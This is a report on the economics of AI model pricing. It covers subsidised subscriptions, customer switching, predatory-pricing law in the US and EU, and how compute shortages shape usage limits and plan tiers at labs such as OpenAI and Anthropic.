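Heavy use costs a lab money, but it also gives the lab information. Users' corrections, complaints and abandoned tasks show where a model fails, and the lab can use some of this material to train its next model. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) lists such feedback loops among the features of the AI model market and warns that they could produce "durable leadership through cumulative learning". If so, a lab would have good reason to attract users early, even at a loss.

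The OECD's own figures suggest that usage data hasn't been decisive so far. The OECD tracks which models offer the best performance at a given price. The number of developers with a model in that group rose from two to eight in three years, and models stay in it for only a few months. OpenAI had an early lead in users, which should have helped it pull away if usage data mattered most. Demirer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each had the highest score on a combined benchmark index for roughly a year, but that the top-scoring model began to change more often around April 2024. Usage data may still have helped OpenAI while its rivals made up the difference through better methods or more computing power.

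Learning from usage is a poor reason to subsidise the heaviest users. A lab probably learns less from the ten-thousandth request sent by one developer's script than from the first few sent by an accountant or a farmer. A lab that wanted varied data would do better to attract many light users, as free plans do.

### Free years and holiday gifts

Companies have aimed their largest promotions at those users. From November 2025, OpenAI gave a free year of ChatGPT Go to people in India who signed up. Google and the telecoms company Reliance Jio offered eligible Jio customers 18 months of Google AI Pro. Before the Lunar New Year in 2026, the Chinese company Tencent promised users of its Yuanbao chatbot 1 billion yuan in cash gifts, and Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan to promote its Qwen app.

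A free year can be a reasonable bet because light users cost little to serve. At a 75% margin, someone who uses $4 worth of tokens a month costs a lab about $1, or $12 for the year. If those who stayed then paid $5 a month and used the same amount, the lab would make $48 from each of them in the following year, so it would break even if a quarter of users stayed. Ads could lower that share. The first free years in India were due to end in November 2026, and the share of users who go on to pay will be a useful test of the switching-cost explanation.

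Cash gifts are a riskier way to get users, because someone who installs one company's app for the money can install the next company's app for the same reason.

### Whether customers stay

Most of these explanations depend on customers staying, and the evidence on this differs between consumers and businesses. The best consumer data come from a study by Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, described in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). In April 2026, 2.9% of the consumers in the study's main data paid at least one of these companies. Subscribers often switched or cancelled, which gives rivals a chance to win them over and makes subscription revenue less predictable.

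Some customers don't need to switch labs because they pay for plans from two. In the month when Willison used $1,200 worth of Claude Code, he also used $980 worth of OpenAI's Codex on a second $100 plan, so both labs subsidised him.

Businesses seem to be more loyal. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% to 27% between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. A provider can lose share in a growing market while keeping its customers, because companies tend to add a second provider without dropping the first. If total spending tripled, for example, a provider whose share fell from 50% to 27% would still sell 62% more.

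The same thing happens on OpenRouter, where switching is unusually easy. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use of 249 models from January to April 2025 and examined the release of three new ones. Developers adopted all three within weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious effect on rivals' models. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly, with no obvious fall in use of any competitor.

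Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues extended the work to December 2025 and to more launches. Claude 4 Sonnet also took most of its users from its predecessor. But labs' market shares changed a lot over the year. Anthropic had as much as half of OpenRouter use in early 2025, Google reached just over 40% by mid-year, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them existed in February.

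Growth explains much of the apparent contradiction here too. Use of OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. A lab that kept all its existing business but won no new work would have lost about four-fifths of its share. Launches therefore matter even if they rarely take customers from rivals, because new work goes to new models. The launch studies can't establish how much switching happens, though, because they compare use shortly before and after a release. They could miss customers who are slow to switch, and they can't separate the effect of a launch from that of other events that month.

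Evidence on multihoming is weaker than it appears. Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code and the chat apps SillyTavern and Shapes Inc each used a mixture of models, but each app has many users, each of whom might use only one model. Demirer and colleagues examined records of individual firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms using more than one model still did over 90% of their work with a single model, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. Nearly all the popular models on Azure were OpenAI's, however, so a firm that used two may have had only one supplier.

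OpenRouter's customers are also a poor sample of all AI users. Many are young technology companies, and nearly half of recent use was programming. The service's main attraction is that customers can change models without rewriting their software, so they should switch more than most. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes it as surprising that older models kept so many users even there. It suggests that testing a replacement may be expensive, that developers may have built their software around one model, or that the models may be good at different things. Only the first two are switching costs, since a customer who stays because Claude is better at a particular job will leave when another model is better at it.

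### What this asks of new releases

Under the retention formula, a new model can be valuable even if it attracts no new subscribers. Suppose a lab has 10 million subscribers and expects to earn $120 a year from each one who stays. If half stay each year, their future business is worth $1.2 billion. If a better model raises that share to 60%, their future business is worth $1.8 billion. A lab that has spent heavily to acquire subscribers has more to lose from falling behind than one that made a profit on them from the start.

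How often a lab needs to release depends on which customers it wants to keep. Programmers on OpenRouter moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to Claude 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. People who used AI for trivia or marketing had still not moved to the newest version of their preferred Gemini model by December 2025. Programmers are also among the heaviest users of flat-rate plans, so a lab often loses the most money on the customers who most want frequent flagship releases. If a model stays among the best for its price for only a few months, as the OECD found, a lab needs several good releases a year to keep these customers.

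The new model doesn't always have to be the most capable one. Grok Code Fast 1 won its share by being fast and cheap. Demirer and colleagues found that 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025 went through models scoring about 0.6 or less on their index, when the best available model scored above 0.7. But these customers paid by the token, so they had more reason to economise than subscribers on a flat plan. A flagship is probably more important for attracting subscribers than for attracting OpenRouter customers.

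Labs can also keep subscribers by giving them more use of existing models. OpenAI has repeatedly reset its subscribers' usage limits early. Megalaa and colleagues think the resulting goodwill helped cause a surge in the use of Codex and forced Anthropic to abandon several planned cuts to its own subscriptions. A reset requires no new model or new safety tests, but it uses chips that could have served paying API customers.

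## Whether low AI prices are predatory under competition law

Most below-cost prices are legal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Predatory Pricing and Antitrust Law*, written from a business perspective, says that loss leaders and short promotions raise no antitrust concerns. Low prices become illegal when a company uses them to eliminate competition, and American and European courts disagree about what proves that.

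### How courts test a low price

In 1975 the Harvard law professors Areeda and Turner proposed that courts compare a price with marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A price below marginal cost loses money on each extra sale and can drive out a rival that is just as efficient. Company accounts rarely show marginal cost, so Areeda and Turner suggested average variable cost as a substitute. Suppose a bakery pays $300 a day in rent and $1 per loaf for flour, power and hourly labour. If it sells 200 loaves a day, its average variable cost is $1 and its average total cost is $2.50. Under the Areeda-Turner rule, the bakery can charge $1.50 a loaf, even though it loses $200 a day at that price, but it can't charge 80 cents.

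The US Supreme Court made recoupment a requirement too in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993). The cigarette maker Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to force Liggett to raise its prices. The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months. Liggett still lost, because Brown & Williamson had only about 12% of the market and could have recovered its losses only if larger rivals had also kept their prices high.

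Since then, a plaintiff has had to prove both that the price was below cost and that the seller had a "dangerous probability" of recouping its losses. The Court didn't choose a measure of cost, but most lower courts use average variable cost. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) calls the test nearly impossible to satisfy and cites a count in which no plaintiff won a federal case in the six years after the ruling. Lina Khan criticised the test in 2024, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies. She said at the FTC workshop *Competition Snuffed Out* that the Court had preferred to miss some real predation rather than risk punishing low prices.

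EU law is stricter, but it applies only to companies that are already dominant. In *AKZO* (1991), a case about a chemicals company that had cut prices to punish a smaller rival, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company's price is presumed illegal if it is below average variable cost. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is illegal if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. A dominant bakery could therefore break the law by charging $1.50 a loaf. In *France Télécom* (2009), a case about cheap broadband, the Court rejected the company's argument that the European Commission also had to prove that the company could recoup its losses.

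### Which costs count

The same AI subscription can pass or fail a price-cost test depending on what counts as a variable cost. Suppose a $20 plan costs a lab $8 a month per average subscriber in electricity and other running costs, $16 in chips and $12 as a share of training. If only the running costs are variable, the plan passes easily. If the chips are variable too, the plan costs $24 and fails. Training brings the total to $36, which matters mainly in the EU, where evidence that a dominant lab meant to eliminate a rival could count against it.

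Chips are a variable cost if the lab can avoid paying for them by serving fewer requests. A lab that rents them by the hour can do that, but one that owns them or has signed a long contract can't. Anthropic's long contract for computing capacity is therefore close to a fixed cost, while the capacity it rented at short notice looks more like a variable one. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) points out that Google designs its own chips and runs its own cloud. Google might therefore pass a variable-cost test at a price at which a lab with rented chips would fail, even if both used the same amount of computing. This difference matters less when a court examines a longer period, because more contracts expire within it.

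An economist would also count as a cost the API sales that a lab gives up when chips are short, but an American court probably wouldn't. The Department of Justice accused American Airlines of predatory pricing at its Dallas hub, arguing in part that the airline had given up profits to add flights on contested routes. In 2003, an appeals court refused to treat forgone profits as a cost.

Training is a fixed cost, so Areeda and Turner's rule leaves it out. European courts include it in average total cost, but someone has to decide how to divide it. If a lab spends $1 billion training a model for 10 million subscribers, the cost is $10 per subscriber per month over ten months, or $20 over five. In *France Télécom*, the Commission spread the cost of signing up a customer over four years. Spreading training costs over that long would understate the monthly cost of a model that stays competitive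 for a few months. The lab also sells the same model through its API, and any split of the training cost between the subscription and the API is partly arbitrary.

The choice of cost measure matters for whole companies too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue easily covered the cost of serving customers but fell just short of its total operating costs. OpenAI's revenue was far below total cost in the third quarter, but outsiders can't tell how much of its spending was variable.

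A plaintiff would probably challenge the subscriptions rather than the whole company, but the evidence on subscriptions is too weak to decide even the narrowest version of the test. Under the earlier assumptions, Anthropic could spend anywhere from 67 cents to $1.50 serving subscribers for each dollar they pay. Stories about extreme users wouldn't help much in court, because average variable cost is calculated across all subscribers, including those who hardly use the plan.

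*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) calls the free chatbots of the time "a clear case of selling below cost". But advertising can now pay for some free use, and a court would have to decide whether to count that revenue.

### Could a lab earn its losses back?

Suppose a lab loses $5 a month on each of 10 million subscribers for two years, or $1.2 billion in total, and its rivals then leave the market. To recover any of that loss, the lab has to charge more than its costs. If it charges $10 a month above cost and keeps 6 million subscribers, it needs 20 months to recover the full amount, ignoring interest. If a competitor with a similar model arrives after six months, the lab will have recovered only $360 million.

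The economist John McGee made a similar argument in 1958, as Wansley and Weinstein recount. A predator with 75% of the market loses about three times as much as all its rivals together, and the rivals can shut down until prices rise and then return. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the argument stronger for AI. If a developer goes bankrupt, other companies can keep selling access to its open-weight model. But the model stops improving, so it holds down the price of older capabilities more than the price of the newest ones.

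Customers can also leave. Chan and colleagues cite data showing that one in five AI users uses more than one app. They expect businesses to be harder to win over, because companies build their data systems, compliance checks and staff training around one provider.

The main argument on the other side is that AI could be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency towards this in the market for the most capable models, because training is expensive and each further use is cheap. By October 2024, when they revised their analysis, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They now described the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which companies with near-identical products undercut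 each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more sale, even if none of them is engaged in predatory pricing.

Korinek and Vipra kept their concern about entry costs in the revision. They cited an estimate that spending on computing power to train leading models had roughly tripled every year. If labs together earn $60 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each needs $10 billion to train competitive models, the market can support at most six labs. If training costs triple and earnings only double, it can support at most four. They thought it unclear whether training costs or earnings would grow faster. They also warned that a lab with better internal models could use them to improve its next model faster and extend its lead.

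Some AI startups have already stopped competing. In 2024, Microsoft hired key staff from Inflection, Amazon from Adept, and Google from Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra link these deals to rising investment costs, so labs can leave the market even if nobody is trying to price them out.

Low prices could speed this up by frightening a rival's investors. Wansley and Weinstein describe a cable television company in Sacramento that cut prices drastically when a well-funded competitor arrived. The competitor's backers stopped funding it, and it left the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on outside money to pay for computing, so losing that funding is a more plausible danger for them than running out of customers.

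Even so, a US claim against a single lab would probably fail today because the plaintiff couldn't show that the lab was likely to recoup its losses. Even if only a few labs survived, they would still have to avoid undercutting each other, and Liggett's case failed on that problem. OpenAI and Anthropic charge identical prices for their flagship models, but both have cut prices this year.

In the EU, the harder question is whether an AI company is dominant. *AKZO* treats a market share of 50% as evidence of dominance, but OpenAI had only 27% of enterprise spending on language models in 2025. ChatGPT might have a much larger share of a market limited to consumer chatbots, but a smaller share if the market also included search engines.

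### Investors who sell before prices rise

Wansley and Weinstein argue that predatory pricing can pay off even if customers never pay high prices. In what they call venture predation, venture capital firms fund a startup to sell below cost. The startup drives out its rivals and takes most of the market, and the early investors then sell their shares to people who expect monopoly profits. If those profits never arrive, the new shareholders bear the loss.

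The main example is Uber, which raised about $24 billion from private investors and lost at least $3 billion in each of the three years before its 2019 share offering. Executives told prospective investors to expect an adjusted profit margin of 25% once competition eased. Uber didn't report an operating profit until the second quarter of 2023, but the venture firm Benchmark had already made about $5.8 billion on its early investment.

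One test of the theory is how AI labs set prices before their share offerings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was considering significant price cuts before its own and Anthropic's expected offerings. A venture predator might cut prices then if it thought investors would pay more for growth than for profit. But OpenAI also expected Anthropic to cut its prices, and matching a rival's cut is ordinary competition.

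Anthropic doesn't fit the theory well. It nearly covered its operating costs in the first half of 2026, so investors can expect it to make money without believing it will become a monopoly. OpenAI's losses look more like Uber's, but its share of enterprise spending has fallen and its main rivals are still in the market. Wansley and Weinstein also argue that Uber never developed a better product or lower costs than its competitors. AI labs, by contrast, have improved their products a lot while the cost of a given level of performance has fallen.

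When a lab sells new shares, it keeps the money and can spend it on computing. Venture predation requires early investors to sell their own shares, which they often can't do until some months after an offering. Heavy selling by those investors, followed by large price rises or a collapse, would be much better evidence for the theory than the offering itself.

Going public also makes below-cost pricing harder to continue, because a listed company has to publish its losses, and rivals' lenders can then see that its low prices are subsidized. Wansley and Weinstein would let plaintiffs prove recoupment by showing that investors bought shares expecting the company to recover its losses. Under that rule, an AI lab's prospectus could become evidence against it if the prospectus promised higher margins after rivals left.

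### Companies that fund AI from other businesses

Google can cover its AI losses with search profits. Chan and colleagues compare its position with Microsoft's in the 1990s, when Microsoft used Windows profits to give away Internet Explorer. Netscape, which needed to earn money from its own browser, couldn't compete. An extra copy of a browser costs almost nothing, but every AI answer uses computing power, so a rich parent company could be an even greater advantage in AI.

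Google could profit from such a subsidy without ever raising the price of AI. Suppose it loses $3 a month on a subscriber who would otherwise have switched to ChatGPT, but keeps earning $5 a month from showing that subscriber search ads. Google is then $2 a month better off than if it had lost the subscriber. Chan and colleagues leave open whether a subsidy would actually be profitable for Google.

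At the FTC workshop, Stacy Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, described Amazon similarly. She said it lost $3 billion selling books below cost in its first six years, and may now use the fees it charges other sellers to fund below-cost sales elsewhere. *Rummaging through the Bottom of Pandora’s Box*, an article in the Virginia Law and Business Review, calls using fees this way contemporaneous recoupment. The usual American test is hard to apply to it, because under that test losses come first and higher prices later. European law is more flexible. In *Tetra Pak II* (1996), the Court of Justice upheld a finding of predatory pricing against a packaging company in a market next to the one it dominated.

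Bundling and distribution may be better targets than prices for a case against Google. The US government won its case against Microsoft largely because the company tied its browser to Windows and blocked Netscape's distribution. Chan and colleagues stress that cross-subsidies can benefit consumers, and recommend that regulators watch for bundling and for companies that shut rivals out of distribution. Matching a subsidised price is still expensive for a lab without another business, even if the subsidy is legal.

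### What regulators have done

No competition authority is known to have accused an AI lab of predatory pricing. The inquiries that *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes concern chips and mergers. The FTC is reportedly investigating the chip designer Arm, and the Department of Justice is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gail Slater, who used to run the department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through methods that include "pricing advantages". Subscribers sued four AI companies in September 2026, but over an alleged agreement to slow development, not over low prices (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

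FTC commissioner Holyoak (2025) gave her personal views in a June 2025 speech, *Antitrust and AI*. She said she knew of no company that made a profit from foundation models alone. She expected pressure to consolidate once investors tired of the losses. Her main concern was a strategy called "open early, closed late", in which a company attracts developers with cheap access, then restricts it or raises fees once it is dominant. She opposed rules about what AI companies should charge. If a foreign government subsidised very cheap AI, she thought consumers could benefit but that the US government should examine the risk to national security.

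India would be a natural place for a complaint because OpenAI and Google have offered free plans there. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Antitrust Watchdog Flags Algorithmic Collusion Risk, Urges Self-Audits*, 22% of AI startups in a study for the Competition Commission of India mentioned predatory pricing. They seem to have meant that companies could use AI to set predatory prices, not that AI itself is too cheap. ProMarket reports that the study favours acting only after someone has proved harm. In 2017 the commission dismissed a complaint about Reliance Jio's free mobile service because Jio was a new entrant and not dominant. A new AI company with a free plan could use the same defence.

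Vipra and Korinek suggest that regulators regularly collect cost data from AI companies, which would at least let them apply the first part of the test. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, opposes early intervention, noting that digital-market leaders such as Nokia and BlackBerry quickly lost their positions. These examples are a better argument against restricting prices than against collecting cost data, because collecting data wouldn't require regulators to predict a winner.

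### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation for low prices | Future prices | Number of labs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | Follow costs, though loss-making plans may become more expensive | Several, with frequent changes of leader |
| Classic predation | Rise well above cost after rivals leave | One, or a few that avoid undercutting each other |
| Venture predation | Rise after early investors sell, unless the lab fails first | Falls, with or without a lasting monopoly |
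| Natural monopoly | Rise to cover training, and further without regulation | Falls as training costs outgrow revenue |
| Subsidy from another business | Stay low while AI protects that business | Fewer independent labs |

A price rise alone won't show which explanation is right. PYMNTS reported that Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said there is "no world in which pricing doesn't significantly evolve". If a $20 plan goes up to $30 because it costs $28 to serve, the lab has stopped losing money on it but hasn't recouped its earlier losses. Classic predation would look more like a rival leaving, the remaining labs' margins rising, and no new competitor entering. Anthropic's adjusted margin instead fell in the third quarter of 2026, as price cuts held back its revenue. Ordinary competition fits that best, although rising training costs could still reduce the number of labs.

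A lab that expects only a few companies to survive has a strong reason to release models early, because if it falls behind, it could lose the funding for its next model. Vipra and Korinek warn that such competition can lead labs to neglect safety research. They don't assume a monopoly would be safer, because a monopolist would have more money to build powerful models faster.

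## How scarce compute decides which customers get which models

A lab that is short of chips can't serve everyone who is willing to pay, so serving one request means giving up whatever it could have earned or learned from another. Economists call this the opportunity cost. Opportunity cost is a large part of why labs keep changing what a $20 or $200 plan includes without changing the price.

Shortages last because labs have to order computing power long before they know how many customers they will have. A lab that buys too much erodes its margins, and one that buys too little loses customers to rivals (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that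 by October the company had committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future computing and infrastructure. But $125 billion to $150 billion of that is for capacity that won't start until between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could put their own needs first because they sell AI themselves.

### What a chip earns from subscribers and from everyone else

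SemiAnalysis estimates that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but use 40% of its inference compute. By that estimate, other customers pay six times as much per unit of compute, which gives a rough measure of the opportunity cost of serving subscribers.

Megalaa and colleagues also estimate that subscriptions lower Anthropic's revenue per megawatt of computing by about $36 million. Combined with subscribers' 10% share of revenue and 40% share of computing, that implies Anthropic earns about $18 million per megawatt from subscribers and $108 million from other customers, for an average of $72 million.

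The gap shrinks to 2.7 times if subscriptions bring in 20% of revenue, the highest share consistent with Kahn's figures, and it disappears if subscriptions also use only 20% of the computing.

Even with a sixfold gap, Anthropic might not gain by closing its subscriptions. Suppose it moves all the subscribers' computing to the API. If companies are already waiting to buy that capacity at today's prices, API revenue grows from $90 to $150. If nobody is waiting, Anthropic has to cut its API prices until customers use two-thirds more computing. If customers responded to lower prices as they do on OpenRouter, the price would have to fall by about 37%, and Anthropic's total revenue would fall from $100 to $94.

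The case for limiting subscribers' usage depends on other customers waiting for that compute. Anthropic's prospectus says demand for its computing has historically exceeded capacity, which suggests that customers often are waiting, at least during American working hours.

### Why a lab sells a worse version

Customers differ widely in how much they will spend. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) cites Ramp data in which the median company spends $136 a year per employee on AI, while a company at the 99th percentile spends almost $90,000. Any single price would shut out most low-spending companies or undercharge high-spending ones, so sellers offer several versions and let customers choose.

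Suppose a lab has one developer and four casual users as possible customers. The developer would pay up to $200 a month for the flagship model and $60 for a small one. Each casual user would pay up to $40 for the flagship and $20 for the small one. Serving the flagship costs $30 per customer, and serving the small model costs $5.

If the lab sells only the flagship, its most profitable price is $200, which earns it $170 from the developer. If it adds the small model at $20, it makes $15 from each casual user. But the developer could now buy the small model and come out $40 ahead, so the lab has to cut the flagship's price to $160. The lab's total profit is then $190.

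Now suppose the lab puts a usage limit on the small plan. The limit saves no computing, but it bothers the developer much more than the casual users, so the plan is now worth $30 to the developer and $18 to each casual user. Making the small plan worse lets the lab charge $18 for it and $188 for the flagship, which raises the lab's profit to $210.

Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen worked out the general case in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). A monopolist gives its keenest customers the quality they would get if price equalled cost, and gives everyone else less than that so the keenest customers don't trade down. Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, in *Damaged Goods* (1996), described companies that pay extra to make a product worse. IBM's cheaper LaserPrinter E was its ordinary printer with added chips that halved its speed by making it pause. They also showed that a damaged version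 can leave everybody better off, because the alternative may be no cheap version. Even with the usage limit, the developer in the example pays $12 less than when the lab sold only the flagship.

AI plans fit this theory only partly. A small model costs less to run, so a plan without the flagship isn't damaged in Deneckere and McAfee's sense. A fair test of whether a lab is rationing compute or just sorting its customers is whether the restriction saves compute when compute is scarce.

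| Restriction | When it saves computing | Whom it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Five-hour and weekly usage windows | At busy times; hardly at all when chips are idle | Steady users from people who work in long bursts |
| Credits priced per token | Whenever customers economise | People who will pay for more from people who stop |
| Separate meter for the most expensive model | Whenever that model is in demand | People who need the flagship from people who merely prefer it |
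| Automatic routing to a smaller model | On easy requests | Nobody, since the lab decides request by request |
| Ban on third-party tools | When the tools run without supervision | People from software |
| Features sold only through the API | When subscribers would use them heavily | Individuals from companies building products |

A plan's main meter already counts use of a larger model more heavily, so a separate limit, such as Anthropic's cap on Fable, is useful only if the main meter undercounts use of that model or the chips that run it are especially scarce. Undercounting is quite possible, because SemiAnalysis found that the meters weigh tokens differently from the price lists.

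Providers restrict which software can use a subscription because automated use can consume the whole allowance. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped its plans from covering third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw. It then announced that from June 15 automated work would draw on a separate pool of credits at API prices, while people typing into Claude Code kept their flat rate. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), which collects subscribers' comments from online forums, includes warnings between users that Google would close the account of anyone who connected an agent to an AI Pro plan.

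Mussa and Rosen modeled a seller with no competitors. A lab that makes its $20 plan worse to protect sales of its $200 plan can lose the customer to another lab's $20 plan, so competition limits how much labs can degrade their cheaper plans.

### Models that cost too much to offer widely

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a lab withdrawing a model because of its running cost. OpenAI launched it in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, its standard model. At those prices, summarising the 125,000-token research paper from the earlier example would cost about $9.50, against 32 cents with GPT-4o. Summarising two such papers would cost nearly as much as a $20 plan.

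Only subscribers to the $200 plan got GPT-4.5 on the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run the model, and that $20 subscribers would have to wait until it had added tens of thousands more. They got access about a week later. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep such an expensive model in the API. In April it said it would remove GPT-4.5 in July and pointed developers to GPT-4.1, which it said was similar or better on many tasks at a much lower cost. Developers who preferred GPT-4.5's writing complained, but its lead over other models was too small to justify the price.

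Labs now tend to restrict their most expensive models from release, as Anthropic does with Fable and OpenAI with GPT-6 Pro. Some restrictions are temporary. LongYield (2026), an investor newsletter, reported in May that Anthropic's Opus models were disappearing from cheaper plans, but Claude Pro includes Opus today. Labs also limit some models, such as Claude Mythos, to vetted customers for reasons other than cost.

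### Limits and routing in 2025

Anthropic's weekly limits on Claude took effect at the end of August 2025. The company blamed nonstop use, account sharing and the resale of access. Subscribers to its largest plan who reached the limit could buy more usage at API prices, so some of the heaviest subscribers became API customers.

OpenAI tried to save compute in a less visible way. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu, and most stayed with the default. GPT-5, launched on August 7, replaced the menu with a router, software that sends each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model. Reasoning models use many more tokens because they write out long intermediate steps before answering. The router chose based on how hard the request looked, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked the model to think hard. Once users reached their usage limit, a smaller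 model handled their requests.

OpenAI presented the router as a convenience because users no longer had to choose a model, but many subscribers saw it as a cut in service. They had lost GPT-4o and several other models overnight, and the router was broken for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Within a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. By the end of the week it had let people choose between fast and reasoning modes again and raised the reasoning limit for $20 subscribers from 200 to 3,000 messages a week.

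According to figures Altman published that week, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and among $20 subscribers it rose from 7% to 24%. The router gave expensive answers to many people who had never asked for them, which doesn't fit the complaint that routing was only a way to save money. It may still have saved some money on subscribers who used to leave a reasoning model switched on for easy questions. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing free and Go users automatically and made the fast model their default, as one would expect if the router had been adding to the company's costs.

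### Peak hours and metered credits in spring 2026

In late March 2026, Anthropic tightened Claude's limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time because demand had begun to exceed its capacity, according to LongYield. This kind of restriction suits a shortage best, since it applies only when a subscriber's request is likely to displace someone else's. OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits, Axios reported.

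GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, had a harder version of the same problem because its Copilot assistant offers models from Anthropic and other labs. When a customer uses Copilot heavily, GitHub can owe another company significant fees. LongYield reports that GitHub paused new Copilot sign-ups in April, citing unsustainable demand for computing. In June it began billing by usage, with a monthly allowance of credits that customers spend at token prices.

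Some customers reacted badly. One Copilot subscriber quoted by TokenPlans used up a month's allowance and almost $8 more on two requests to Sonnet 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, and wrote about it under the heading "Cancelled my sub today". A subscriber to the $200 plan of Cursor, another coding tool, said one small task with Opus 5.5 took about 21% of the month's quota. TokenPlans found the angriest comments were about plans that charged API rates against a fixed dollar allowance. It also warns that the loudest customers aren't representative, and no published figure shows how many people cancelled.

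Employers who pay by the token have started rationing AI themselves. Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies, most of which now cap spending. Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. A large American aerospace manufacturer set its cap at $250, which some of its heaviest users spent in four days. It also switched off Opus 4.8 and the faster service. A travel technology company left Opus available but made Sonnet the default, so staff have to choose the more expensive model.

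Employees look for ways around these limits, much as subscribers do. Some draft their ideas in Microsoft's Copilot chat, which comes unmetered with their company's office software, before they use tokens on Claude or Codex. At many of the companies, though, most staff never come near the cap. An employee's access to the best model can depend more on a manager's budget than on the lab's decisions.

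### OpenAI changes its limits five times

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI loosened its usage limits, tightened them three times and loosened them again. On July 13, soon after releasing the efficient GPT-5.6 Sol, it removed the five-hour limit on Codex and ChatGPT Work, its tool for longer office tasks, leaving only a weekly limit. On August 25 it restored the five-hour limit for $20 subscribers.

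Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex and ChatGPT engineering, gave two reasons for restoring the five-hour usage limit on ChatGPT Plus accounts, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI重启ChatGPT Plus账号五小时限额机制，Pro账号暂不受影响* (2026). Shorter windows spread out demand, so fewer people use the servers at once. They also protect new and occasional users, some of whom had used up a week's allowance in one sitting without noticing. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Bad news* that OpenAI said the limit would let it keep weekly allowances generous. OpenAI reset the weekly allowance of everyone affected to soften the change.

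The limit most affected people who code only at weekends. If each five-hour window allowed an eighth of the weekly total, for example, someone who worked ten hours on Saturday and ten on Sunday could use at most half of their weekly allowance. Another Chinese site, 智东西, reports in *Codex恢复5小时限额，用户哀嚎* (2026) that users asked OpenAI to lift the limit at weekends or make it optional. Developers outside the United States, for whom $20 is a lot of money, compared the plan unfavourably with those for Chinese models such as Qwen. Some readers doubted the official explanation because Sottiaux had recently said that OpenAI wasn't short of compute.

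智东西 suggests another motive for the five-hour limit. Resellers offer cheap ChatGPT accounts that buyers use for a day and then discard. Without the limit, a buyer could use a week's allowance in that day, and one user estimated that the change in July had made such accounts five times as valuable. A limit that prevents this saves OpenAI a lot of computing and drives away few honest customers.

OpenAI exempted its $100 and $200 subscribers from the limit, which gave $20 subscribers a reason to upgrade, much as in the example of the developer and the usage limit. If OpenAI had only wanted to spread out demand, it would have limited the $100 and $200 subscribers first, since each can use far more at once.

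On September 11, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that demand for GPT-6 Astra had strained OpenAI's systems, even though the company had expanded its computing 9.5-fold since 2023. OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to the $200 plan while it added capacity. Unlike the price increase that economics textbooks would recommend in a shortage, a pause protects existing subscribers and avoids an announcement that ChatGPT costs more.

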